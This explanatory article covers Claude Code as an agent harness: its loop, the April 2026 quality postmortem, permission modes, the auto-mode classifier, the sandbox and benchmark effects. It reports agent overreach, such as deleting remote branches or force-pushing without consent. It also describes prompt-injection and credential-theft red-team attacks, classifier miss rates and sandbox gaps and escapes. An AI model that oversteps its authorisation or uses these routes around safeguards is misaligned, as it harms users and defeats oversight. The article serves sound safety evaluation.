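# Claude Code as a research and evaluation harness

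## What Claude Code is and how it carries out a task

Claude Code is a coding agent from Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models. A user describes a task in a terminal, and the program lets a Claude model read files, run commands and edit code, step by step, until the task is finished. Its first audience was software developers, but evaluators now use it to measure what models can do, and researchers use it to run experiments. So a fair amount of the published evidence about Claude models is about a model combined with this program.

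Anthropic first offered Claude Code as a "limited research preview" in *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*, and Willison (2025), under the same title, noted the release on 24 February 2025. Anthropic made it generally available with the Claude 4 models, which MacRumors' *Claude 4 Debuts with Two New Models Focused on Coding and Reasoning* (2025) covered on 22 May 2025. By 12 November 2026, when Soldani (2026) checked version 2.1.322 for *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, the program also ran in code editors, on the web and on phones, could schedule its own future work, and could start up to a thousand copies of itself in a single run.

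### Why a model needs a harness

A language model takes in text and produces text. It can write the command to run a test suite but cannot execute it, and it has no memory between requests. If a bug takes a dozen steps to fix, another program has to execute each step, collect the output and send it back with the record of everything so far. That program is the harness, which some papers call a scaffold. It is the software around a language model that gives it instructions, tools and a managed history. Anthropic uses the word in the same sense in its documentation, and describes Claude Code as the layer that provides the tools and manages the model's input.

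Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, compared the source code of eleven coding agents and found the same seven parts in nearly all of them: a loop, a connection to the model, tools, memory management, safety controls, coordination of several agents, and ways for users to add extensions. Mini-SWE-agent, a research program, needs only about 100 lines of Python and gives the model one tool, a command line, with no coordination of agents. Claude Code has 43 tools by their count, which is based on a circulating copy of the source code, not an official release. They also warn that "harness" has two meanings. An agent's harness is the software around a model that lets it act, whereas a benchmark's harness runs a whole agent against test problems.

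### One task, from request to result

Anthropic illustrates the process with the task of fixing the failing tests in a file called auth.ts. The harness first assembles a request to the model. It contains the system prompt, which holds Anthropic's standing instructions; the tool definitions, which give each tool's name and inputs; the text of CLAUDE.md, a file in which a project's owners write down its conventions; and the conversation history, which at this point is just the user's one sentence. Anthropic also lists some smaller items: notes that Claude saved in earlier sessions (the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes), wording for the credit line on code submissions, and, later in a session, a notice when a file the model has read changes on disk.

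The model replies with a tool call, a structured request to act. Here the call names the Bash tool, which runs shell commands, and gives the command `npm test`. The harness checks the call against the user's permission settings and runs the command, which reports three test failures. The harness then adds the call and its output to the history and sends the history back to the model.

On the second turn, the model returns two calls to the Read tool, one for auth.ts and one for the test file. The harness can run these at the same time because neither changes anything, whereas it runs edits and shell commands one after another. It adds the contents of both files to the history. On the third turn, the model calls the Edit tool to change auth.ts and then Bash to rerun the tests, and all three pass. The fourth reply is a sentence of plain text reporting the fix, with no tool call, so the harness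 stops and returns the text with a record of the cost.

This cycle is the agent loop. It ends when the model replies without a tool call, whether or not the tests pass. In Anthropic's example, the model ran the tests again before it finished, but by default the harness would also have ended the run if the model had sent its closing sentence straight after the edit. An evaluator therefore has to check the files independently, because neither the end of a run nor the model's last message shows that the task succeeded.

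Outside observation matches the documentation on this. In *Tracing Claude Code's LLM Traffic*, Sung redirected the requests of version 2.1.19 to a modified server that printed them, and saw the program make tool calls in a loop. The model answering the requests was GLM 4.7, not a Claude model. The harness and the model are separate, so a user can replace either one and keep the other.

### Longer tasks and runs without a user

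Every file the model reads and every line of command output stays in the history. The history has to fit in the context window, the maximum number of tokens (the units in which a model reads and writes text) that the model can take in at once. When a session comes near this limit, Claude Code replaces the older part of the history with a summary and keeps the most recent exchanges, a process called compaction. Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may be lost. A user who writes "do not touch the test files" in the first message could find hours later that the model no longer has that instruction. If the instruction is in CLAUDE.md, the model still receives it after compaction, because the harness sends that file again with every request. Researchers who need the complete record can save the full transcript before each compaction with a hook, a script that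 the harness runs at a fixed point in the loop.

Another way to save space is to use a subagent. The main agent gives part of a task to this second agent, which works through the same loop with its own history and returns only its final answer. The subagent normally starts with an empty history, though the main agent can start it with a copy of the conversation so far. With a subagent, a long search through a codebase adds one paragraph to the main agent's context window instead of the contents of forty files. However, the main agent gets only the conclusion, without the evidence for it.

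Headless mode means running Claude Code from a script, with no person at the keyboard. Anthropic used this name in its earlier documentation but now tends to write "non-interactive mode". The command `claude -p`, followed by a prompt, starts a run and prints the result, either as plain text or in a structured format with a session number and an estimated cost. According to Anthropic, the run loads the same context as an interactive session, including any CLAUDE.md, hooks and extensions on that machine. This matters for experiments because two laboratories can type the same command and send the model different text. The `--bare` option skips all of this context and leaves the model with only the tools for shell commands, reading files and editing files. This makes runs easier to compare but tests a smaller harness than the one most developers use. If a subagent is still working in the background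 when the main agent finishes, the harness waits for ten idle minutes by default, then stops the subagent and discards its partial result.

The Claude Agent SDK, a package for Python and TypeScript, gives more control. Anthropic released it as the Claude Code SDK and, according to OCDevel, renamed it in September 2025. It includes the Claude Code program and lets other software run the same loop, follow each message as it arrives, block a tool call, or cap the number of turns and the money spent. Anthropic notes that a cap of two turns would have stopped the example above before the edit, and that the harness checks spending only after each reply arrives, so a run can exceed its budget. It also notes that the `usage` field leaves out the subagents' tokens, which appear in a different field, so a researcher who reads only `usage` will understate how many tokens a run used.

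### The postmortem of April 2026

Problems with Claude Code in the spring of 2026 showed how much these parts matter. Users complained for weeks that it had become forgetful and careless. Nolan (2026) recounts in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* that the company first implied that nothing was wrong, and later that it had made some changes for users' benefit. On 23 April, Anthropic published *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which traced the complaints to three changes in the product. The model weights had stayed the same, and developers who called the models directly through Anthropic's programming interface (API) had seen no decline. Willison (2026), in a piece of the same title, located all three faults in the harness.

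| Change | In force, 2026 | Models affected |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort cut from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Bug that discarded earlier reasoning after an idle hour | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Length limits in the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

The first change lowered Claude Code's default effort level from high to medium. Claude Code sends this setting with each request to control how much reasoning the model writes before it answers. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that the screen seemed frozen. Anthropic's tests showed that medium effort gave slightly worse results and much shorter waits on most tasks. The company judged the exchange worthwhile, but it underestimated how much users would mind the worse results. A notice in the program explained the change,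 but most people kept the new default. Anthropic now calls the decision the wrong tradeoff and has set the default to high, or to a still higher level for Opus 4.7.

The second change was meant to save money and time. The harness normally keeps the model's reasoning in the history so that the model has a record of why it made each edit. Anthropic's servers also cache a processed copy of recent requests, which makes the next request cheaper and faster, but they drop the copy after a period of inactivity. A user who returns after more than an hour must pay to have the entire history processed again. Anthropic's engineers decided to shorten the history by deleting old reasoning once, when the user returned, but a bug repeated the deletion on every later turn of the session. Each request made the API keep only the latest block of reasoning, and if the user sent a message during a tool call, the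 reasoning behind that call was deleted too. The model kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. The repeated deletions also changed the history, so it no longer matched the cached copies. Anthropic thinks this is probably why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

Human reviewers, automated review and several layers of tests all missed the bug. It appeared only in sessions that had sat idle, which tests rarely reproduce, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to detect. One of them, a change in how the program displayed reasoning, suppressed the bug in most terminal sessions, even when staff tried the public version. Finding the cause took more than a week. Anthropic later reran its automated reviewer on the faulty code, with the related code repositories as context. Opus 4.7 found the bug, but Opus 4.6 did not.

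The third change was a two-sentence instruction in the system prompt. Opus 4.7 tends to write at length, so Anthropic told it to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing showed no loss. During the investigation, engineers removed lines of the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop with the instruction in place, for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic has not named that evaluation or said how much its scores vary between identical runs, so the instruction probably did harm, but it is unclear how much. The 3% figure also doesn't measure the whole decline. According to Nolan, Dave Kennedy, who heads the security firm TrustedSec, said his team measured a 47% fall in code quality, but his count combined defects, security problems and unfinished tasks.

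Anthropic has since promised to run broad evaluations of each model whenever it changes the system prompt, to release risky changes gradually, and to have more of its staff use the exact public version. The last measure addresses a clear weakness, since employees had been testing a different version from the one customers had. Outside researchers' closest safeguard is the version number. Anthropic's *Changelog* lists ten releases between 10 and 18 April 2026, but the release notes from that week, including the long entries for 16 April, do not mention that new length limits had been added to the model's instructions.

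### The user audit

In early April, before the postmortem, a much-discussed complaint appeared on the code-hosting site GitHub. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* traced the account to Stella Laurenzo of the chip company AMD. *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026) also presents the analysis behind the complaint, and includes a note that Claude produced the text from the user's logs. The analysis covers 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls between 30 January and 1 April. In the first two weeks, the model read 6.6 files for every file it edited; by 8 to 23 March, it read 2.0. The share of edits to files it had not recently read rose from 6.2% to 33.7%.

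InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* finds that these symptoms align closely with Anthropic's three causes, but notes that the postmortem does not verify every claim. The dates align less well. The logs end a week into the caching bug and two weeks before the length limits, so the lower default effort setting would have to explain nearly all of the symptoms. In the Hacker News discussion where Anthropic replied, however, the audit's author said the problem persisted at maximum effort. If that was true throughout, the lower default cannot have been the cause.

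The postmortem also does not confirm the audit's starting date. benvanik dates the decline to mid-February and estimates that the model's reasoning had shrunk by about 67% by the end of that month. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, writing on Hacker News as bcherny, pointed to a change on 9 February, when Opus 4.6 arrived with "adaptive thinking", a mode in which the model sets the amount of reasoning on each turn. Anthropic did not include this change among its three causes. But Cherny examined five transcripts from a user with a high effort setting and reported that the turns with invented details contained no reasoning. A fourth cause therefore seems quite possible.

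The audit also linked the decline to the date Claude Code began hiding the model's reasoning from users. Cherny replied that this changed only the display, and that the model had still done the reasoning missing from users' log files. This is a fair objection to any count of visible reasoning, but it does not refute the 67% estimate, which is based on the length of a coded signature attached to each block of reasoning. In the 7,146 cases where both were available, the length of the signature correlated closely with the length of the reasoning text (0.971).

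The claim that Anthropic rationed reasoning according to server load has much weaker support. benvanik reports that before the reasoning was hidden, signature lengths varied by a factor of 2.6 between hours of the day, and that afterward they varied by a factor of 8.8. But the highest value comes from an hour with 13 blocks of reasoning, and the next highest from an hour with 50. Without those two hours, the factor is about 2.6 again. Anthropic denies that it ever intentionally degrades its models, though it told Nolan that demand had stretched its infrastructure.

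All of these figures come from one user's projects, and the work changed during the period. In February the user ran one to three sessions at a time on two parts of a codebase. In early March the user ran five to ten or more at a time, across ten projects. Some of the extra errors and interruptions may reflect harder tasks with less supervision, and the logs do not show how much of the increase came from this rather than from a change in Claude Code.

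## How Claude Code's actions are approved and contained

In the auth.ts example, the harness checked the call to `npm test` against the user's settings before running it. Permissions determine whether an action may start, while the sandbox, a set of operating system limits, restricts which files and network addresses a shell command can reach once it is running. Both matter for research because evaluations and overnight experiments usually run with nobody present to approve actions.

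### The six permission modes

A permission mode is the setting that decides which actions run without a person's approval. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes six.

| Mode | What runs without asking |
|---|---|
| Manual | Reading files, and shell commands that only read |
| Accept edits | The same, plus file edits and common file commands (such as `mkdir`, `mv` and `rm`) in the working directory |
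| Plan | Reading, plus shell commands that a classifier approves; edits wait until the user accepts a plan |
| Auto | Everything, unless the classifier blocks it |
| Don't ask | Reading, plus whatever the user approved in advance; the harness refuses the rest |
| Bypass | Nearly everything, with no check |

Since version 2.1.283, interactive sessions in a terminal or in the VS Code editor start in auto mode on every plan, according to Anthropic. Headless runs start in manual mode unless the user sets another. Because nobody is there to approve calls, the harness blocks any call that needs approval unless a rule, a hook or the researcher's own program approves it. An evaluator who runs `claude -p` without setting a mode could therefore record that a model failed to fix a bug when the harness had blocked the edit. Before version 2.1.302, some headless runs could start in auto mode, so the same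 script may behave differently after an update.

A few actions still require approval in bypass mode. One is deleting a critical directory, such as the user's home directory, though another setting removes that requirement too. Anthropic recommends using bypass mode only inside a container or virtual machine without internet access.

### The order of the checks

When the model requests a tool call, the harness goes through up to six steps, which Anthropic lists in this order:

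1. **Hooks.** A user's script can refuse the call. If the script approves it, the call still has to pass the next two steps.
2. **Deny rules.** A match refuses the call in every mode, including bypass.
3. **Ask rules.** A match sends the call to a person or a supervising program for confirmation. In don't ask mode, the harness refuses it.
4. **Permission mode.** Bypass mode approves almost every call that gets this far, and accept edits mode approves its file operations.
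5. **Allow rules.** A match approves the call. Calls that never need approval, such as reading a project file, also pass here.
6. **Callback.** A function in the researcher's own program decides what is left. Don't ask mode skips this step and refuses the call.

Claude Code checks the permission mode before the allow rules, so a list of allowed tools does not restrict bypass mode. A researcher who allows only the Read tool but selects bypass mode has still given the model the shell and the editing tools. Anthropic's recipe for a locked-down agent combines the list with don't ask mode. The callback never receives calls that an earlier step approved, so a researcher who wants to check every call needs a hook.

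In auto mode, Claude Code applies the user's rules first. It then approves reads and most edits inside the working directory and sends everything else to the classifier, with a few exceptions such as deleting critical directories. While auto mode is on, it ignores very broad allow rules, such as one that permits any Python command, because they would let almost any action skip the classifier.

### Approval fatigue

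Claude Code originally relied on people to approve each risky action. Within weeks, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, users were paying less attention to the requests, a problem known as approval fatigue. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users approve 93% of requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports 97%. Anthropic does not say which period or users either figure covers, so the rise may not be a trend.

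Most requests are probably for harmless commands, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. They reject 3% of individual requests but 39% of the plans that Claude presents, which shows that they can be critical. Many have also arranged to see fewer requests. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that allows some shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

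### How auto mode decides

In auto mode, a second model, called a classifier, allows or blocks each action it reviews. Anthropic tuned the classifier mainly for two problems from its internal testing: agents that take more initiative than the user wanted, and agents that misjudge what an action will affect. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asked the agent to clean up old branches, and it issued a command to delete branches on the remote server, though the user may have meant only the local copies.

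The classifier works in two stages. In the first, it outputs a single token, block or allow, under an instruction to lean toward blocking. Most actions pass this fast filter and run immediately. Only when the filter flags an action does the classifier receive the same material again and write out its reasoning before deciding. In March the classifier ran on Sonnet 4.6. The default is now Sonnet 5, and in many sessions Anthropic's servers run the check as part of the main model's request.

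When Claude Code itself sends the request, the classifier receives the user's messages, the text of CLAUDE.md and the agent's tool calls, except those that only look something up. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that they cannot lead the classifier to a bad decision. It also withholds tool results so that prompt injections in them cannot influence the classifier. Prompt injections are instructions, planted in material the agent reads, that are meant to divert it from the user's task. A separate probe scans tool results before the main model reads them and adds a warning to any that look like an attack.

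Because the classifier is not given tool results, it cannot determine whether the agent looked up or invented the ID of a job it tries to cancel if the user never mentioned that ID. Anthropic tested other versions and found that the classifier did worse on cases of overreach when it was also given the agent's text and the tool results. When it was given only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

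The user can add limits in conversation. If the user writes "don't push", the classifier blocks pushes even when the default rules would allow them. The classifier finds these limits by rereading the conversation at each check, so a limit can be lost if compaction removes the message that stated it. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for any limit that must hold.

Some of auto mode's defaults affect experiments. The classifier blocks Claude Code from launching another agent or an evaluation harness with isolation and approvals turned off. Auto mode also encourages the model to keep working without asking clarifying questions. Switching between auto and manual mode therefore changes the model's behaviour as well as the approvals.

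When an action is blocked, the harness gives the model the reason, and the model can look for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, an interactive session goes back to asking the user. In March, headless runs ended at that point, but now the harness refuses the action and the model keeps working. An overnight experiment can finish normally with several steps missing, so a researcher has to check the record for refused actions before trusting the result.

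### The error rates of March 2026

Anthropic measured the classifier's false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless actions it blocks, and its false-negative rate, which is the share of dangerous actions it lets through.

| Test set | Error | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls from Anthropic employees | False positives | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real cases of overreach | False negatives | 6.6% | 17% |
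| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | False negatives | 1.8% | 5.7% |

In 10,000 harmless calls, the filter alone would block about 850, and the second stage cuts this to about 40. At these average rates, a long session would reach the limit of 20 blocks after about 235 harmless calls with the filter alone, and after about 5,000 with both stages.

The second stage reviews only actions the filter has flagged, so it cannot catch anything the filter missed, and it adds a false negative whenever it wrongly clears a dangerous action. On the 52 real cases, misses rose from three or four to about nine, or 17%. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. The sample also includes only actions that an employee refused or someone flagged afterward, so it leaves out overreach that nobody noticed.

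In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. "Clean up the PR", for example, does not authorise a force-push, which overwrites a project's shared history. Anthropic considers the classifier, with its 17% miss rate, a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise run Claude Code with no checks, but arguably a step backward for people who review every action carefully.

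### The tests of August 2026

Anthropic made auto mode the default on most subscription plans from 14 August 2026. A week earlier, it published new supporting evidence, all from tests it ran or arranged itself, some with outside firms.

In the largest study, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and told them only that it was a coding study. Partway through each session, the study replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused the command in 143 cases (13.6%), while auto mode blocked it in 937 (89%). Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, testers refused six that auto mode allowed, and neither stopped the remaining 110. Testers refused about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. This drop is better evidence of approval fatigue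 than the overall approval rates, because every planted command was dangerous.

The 13.6% figure may still understate the rate for developers at work. The testers used an environment built for the study, where mistakes could not damage their own projects, though they knew they were being evaluated. The 89% figure is also limited because it covers clearly dangerous commands, while the misses in March mostly involved unclear consent.

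Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had already flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence because users chose their own modes, possibly for different work, and because a model graded the sessions.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. It shared the successful ones with Anthropic, which used them to strengthen auto mode's classifier. In a retest on attacks that Anthropic had never received, auto mode caught about half of those it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The improvement on unseen attacks is encouraging, but the 7% includes attacks that Anthropic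 had used to strengthen the classifier.

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test resistance to prompt injection. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. The attempts were 72 scenarios, each repeated ten times, and repeats of one scenario tend to end the same way. The 95% upper limit on the true success rate would be about 0.4% if all 720 attempts were independent, but about 4% if they amounted to only 72 independent trials. The attacks succeeded 5.83% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the closest equivalent mode of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. But they succeeded an average of only 0.09% of the time against the Claude models in bypass mode, which doesn't use the classifier. Most of the resistance in this test therefore came from the models, and the test provides little evidence of how much auto mode adds.

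Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agreed that constant approval requests do not produce safe behaviour, but asked for more independent confirmation of the claims about prompt injection. Two outside results are much less favourable. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a false-negative rate of 81% on deliberately ambiguous tasks. It describes these tasks as a different workload from Anthropic's and says the result does not contradict Anthropic's 17%. *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security researcher Johann Rehberger built an attack on auto mode that worked in up to 80% of attempts, and that Anthropic told him the program was working as designed. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* (Crosley) points out that Rehberger's rates come from sets of five runs. The true rate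 is therefore very uncertain, but even a few successes show that the result of zero in 720 does not extend to every attack.

### The sandbox

Unlike a classifier, which has to judge each action correctly, a sandbox sets limits that apply whatever the model or the user intended. Anthropic introduced one for Claude Code's shell commands in October 2025, and its *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) gives approval fatigue as a main reason. The sandbox uses existing tools, Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. Any program that a command starts inherits the same limits.

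By default, a command in the sandbox can change files only in the working directory and its subdirectories. Its network traffic goes through a proxy outside the sandbox, which allows connections only to approved addresses. Each limit depends on the other, because without the network limit a hijacked agent could read the user's private keys and send them away. It could also regain network access by altering system files if there were no file limit.

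Anthropic found that the sandbox reduced permission requests by 84%, because the harness can let commands run without approval inside the sandbox's limits. That figure measures convenience, though fewer requests may also help users pay attention to those that remain.

The defaults that Anthropic's *Sandboxing* describes leave several gaps for a researcher to close:

- Commands can read most of the computer, including files outside the project. An evaluator who keeps an answer key on the same machine has to block access to it.
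- The sandbox covers only shell commands and the programs they start. The Read and Edit tools depend on the permission system.
- If the sandbox cannot start, Claude Code shows a warning and runs commands without it. A setting called `failIfUnavailable` makes this an error instead.
- If a command fails because of the limits, the model can ask to run it again outside the sandbox. The request goes through the normal permission checks, and a setting can turn the option off.

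The proxy also checks domain names without reading the encrypted traffic, so approving a broad site such as github.com can let data leak through it.

### Faults that Anthropic has disclosed

Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outsiders reported several vulnerabilities in Claude Code. According to Anthropic, three of them arose because Claude Code processed some of a project folder's contents before users had answered its prompt asking whether they trusted the folder. In the most direct case, a downloaded project could include settings that ran its author's code on the user's machine. Neither the permission mode nor careful review of the agent's actions would have helped, because the agent had not yet done anything. Anthropic fixed all three by making Claude Code wait to process those contents until the user agrees to trust the folder.

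In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked an employee into pasting a malicious prompt into Claude Code. The prompt resembled ordinary work instructions but included a step that would send login credentials to an outside address. Claude completed the theft in 24 of 25 runs. This attack was therefore reliable, but the 96% success rate may not hold for other attacks, because every run used the same prompt.

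The defences in the model and the classifier depend on comparing an action with what the user wants. Here the instruction came from the user, so there was no mismatch to detect. Anthropic notes that a human contractor given the same instructions would have done the same thing. It concludes that only limits on the environment work in this case: a network limit that blocks the upload and a file limit that keeps the credentials out of reach. The default sandbox restricts network access more fully than file access, since commands can read most of the computer. In an interactive session, a request to reach a new network address normally produces another prompt, which a tired user may approve.

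Anthropic has since added a group of actions that the classifier is designed never to approve in auto mode, even if the user asks. The group includes sending secrets to outside addresses, so the new rule might stop a prompt like the February one. Anthropic has not reported rerunning that prompt with the rule, and the classifier would still have to recognise the action.

Limits on the environment can also fail. An outside report showed that files could be sent out of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, through an address on the approved list. Anthropic has fixed this fault. O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) found in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* that recent Claude models reached outside deliberately weakened sandboxes in a fifth to a third of cases.

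## What Claude Code does to evaluation scores

When a Claude model solves 80% of a benchmark's tasks, some of that score may be due to the harness it ran in. Published estimates of how much Claude Code contributes differ widely. One benchmark score nearly doubled when researchers switched to Claude Code, but two later comparisons showed almost no difference.

### How an evaluation runs

Evaluators use a framework that starts a fresh container for each task, installs Claude Code in it and runs it in headless mode with the task's instruction. The run ends when the agent finishes or reaches a limit on time, steps or tokens. The benchmark's tests then check the files or the answer the agent left.

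Harbor, a framework from the team behind the benchmark Terminal-Bench, follows this pattern closely. Each Harbor task consists of an instruction, a container and a test script. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's framework, runs Claude Code through an add-on package called inspect_swe. According to Meridian Labs' *Claude Code*, the package's documentation, Inspect receives model requests from the container and forwards them to the model's provider. The evaluator can therefore intercept each request or run Claude Code with another company's model.

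Default settings can affect evaluation results. Unless the evaluator names a version, inspect_swe can download the current stable release, so the same script may test different software in March and in June. By default, it also retries refusals three times, which would distort a study of how often a model refuses. Harbor uses Claude Code's default reasoning effort unless told otherwise, so a change to that default, like the reduction in March 2026, would affect scores even if the evaluator's configuration stayed the same.

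### The jump on CORE-Bench

The best evidence for a large effect comes from CORE-Bench Hard, a benchmark in which an agent receives the code of a published scientific paper, installs its dependencies, runs the code and answers questions about the results. Researchers at Princeton had tested many models on it for their Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), using CORE-Agent, a harness that works with any model. Opus 4.5 scored 42%. Nicholas Carlini then ran the same model in Claude Code and got 78%, which the HAL team checked and reported in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*.

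The team also found faults in nine tasks. To allow for small variations, it had accepted any number within a range calculated from three manual runs. When the three runs agreed exactly, the range was a single number, so a tiny rounding difference counted as a wrong answer. Other questions had more than one valid reading. The team marked Opus 4.5's answers to eight tasks as correct and removed the ninth because its dataset was no longer online. This raised the score to about 95%.

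Of the 53-point rise, 36 points came with the change of harness and 17 with the corrected grading. HAL's leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, gives a manually corrected score only for the Claude Code run. The same corrections might have raised CORE-Agent's score, so the fair comparison is between the uncorrected scores, 42% for CORE-Agent (19 of 45 tasks) and 78% for Claude Code (35 of 45). Each score comes from a single run, but a gap of 16 tasks is much larger than repeated runs normally produce. The Claude Code run cost $87 and the CORE-Agent run more than $150, though HAL's costs don't include discounts for cached input.

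The effect was smaller for other models, and for one it went the other way:

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |

The HAL team suggested that Anthropic may have tuned the Claude 4.5 models to work well with Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which helped weaker models, may have hindered a stronger one. The table gives some support to the second hypothesis. In CORE-Agent, Opus 4.5 scored nine points below its predecessor, Opus 4.1, which suggests that something in that harness was lowering its score.

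### METR's comparison

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, got a very different result with the same model in February 2026. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a task takes a human when the model completes such tasks about half the time. It normally uses two general harnesses of its own, ReAct and Triframe. ReAct is little more than the basic agent loop. Triframe generates several possible actions at each step, has the model rate them and executes the best. Some readers suspected that these harnesses understate what models can do, given how much work has gone into Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

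METR ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, both through inspect_swe, and compared the results with its earlier measurements of Opus 4.5 in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe. It then used a bootstrap, resampling the data at random many times and recalculating the result each time. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of these samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

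METR considered whether it had handicapped Claude Code. The first runs had a budget of 8 million tokens, and the score was still rising as the agent approached that limit. A second measurement with a budget of 32 million tokens barely changed the result. METR also read transcripts of tasks on which Claude Code did much worse than ReAct, and rescored some correct answers that the scoring code had rejected because of stray spaces or line breaks.

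Other failures came from the agent itself. In one run, Opus 4.5 wrote a four-step plan, realised at the fourth step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. In another task, which allowed only a limited number of queries to a function, the model repeatedly used most of them in a script that didn't print the results. METR thinks that extra prompting, such as telling the agent not to give up early, could improve the scores moderately. It also points out that people mostly use Claude Code interactively and correct it as it works, which doesn't happen in a benchmark.

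### Reruns as the missing control

A figure near 50% means that neither harness was ahead, but it doesn't show how large a difference METR could have missed. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, put limits on that difference. They ran seven models in Claude Code, in the minimal mini-SWE-agent and in OpenCode, an open-source coding agent with more tools than mini-SWE-agent. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, which contains 500 real bug reports from Python projects, each with tests that a correct fix must pass. All seven models attempted the 45 hardest tasks, which would each take an engineer at least an hour. Four of the models also attempted 445 of the remaining tasks.

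The study differs from others in that the researchers repeated a run without changing the model, the harness or the tasks. Scores vary between such runs because models do not produce the same output every time. Liu and Han cite earlier work in which scores from ten identical runs on SWE-bench Verified differed by up to 6 points. This variation makes it hard to interpret the differences of 0 to 8 points that *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) reports between harnesses on the same model.

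On the 45 hard tasks, changing the harness reversed 13% of outcomes at the median, as did a rerun, while changing the model reversed 26%. A single run can easily mislead. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the three harnesses finished within 0.2 points of one another on the 445 tasks in the first run. In the second, mini-SWE-agent fell a statistically significant 3.4 points behind OpenCode, which on its own would have looked like a harness effect. Over both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and not significant.

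The pass rates on the larger set, with reruns after a comma, were:

| Model | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 (391 tasks) | 95.1% | 93.4% | 93.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 82.7%, 84.0% | 82.9%, 84.3% | 82.7%, 80.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 78.2% | 70.1% | 79.3% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 69.7% | 66.6% | 71.5%, 70.3% |

Averaged over the four models, scores were 0.2 points higher in Claude Code than in mini-SWE-agent (90% interval −0.9 to +1.2). Both Qwen models did slightly worse in Claude Code, while Opus 5.5, the only Claude model, did 2 points better (90% interval 0.4 to 3.9). Opus 5.5 solved 11 tasks only in Claude Code and three only in mini-SWE-agent. Its improvement is not significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and it disappears on the hard tasks (36, 37 and 36 solved in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent). For someone evaluating a Claude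 model, the interval for Opus 5.5 is more relevant than the four-model average.

A two-point difference can still decide a ranking. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports 99.4% for Opus 5 in Claude Code and 97.5% for Kimi K3 in mini-SWE-agent on its repaired version of a harder coding benchmark. This 1.9-point gap is about as large as the difference Liu and Han measured between the same two harnesses with Opus 5.5.

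Only tasks with different outcomes in the two runs help distinguish the harnesses, so a comparison on few tasks can detect only large differences. On 45 tasks, two runs typically disagree on about six. Even if all six favoured the same harness, the result would be only barely significant, since six tosses of a fair coin all land the same way about 3% of the time. At this rate of disagreement, a 45-task comparison would detect a true difference of 13 points only about half the time. With 445 tasks, an evaluator would detect a difference of about 5 points four times in five. Many published gains from a change of harness are smaller than 12 points, and some are smaller than 5.

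Costs differed more than scores, but the difference again depended on the model. With Opus 5.5, an attempt at a hard task cost $0.42 in Claude Code and $0.39 in each of the other two harnesses. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Claude Code cost three to four times as much as OpenCode, with no detectable gain in score. The extra cost comes partly from the instructions and tool definitions that Claude Code sends with every request, which take up about 16,600 tokens, compared with about 800 for mini-SWE-agent. But a light harness can still be expensive. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent took 141 steps per task, compared with 104 for Claude Code, resent a growing history at each step, and used the most tokens of the three.

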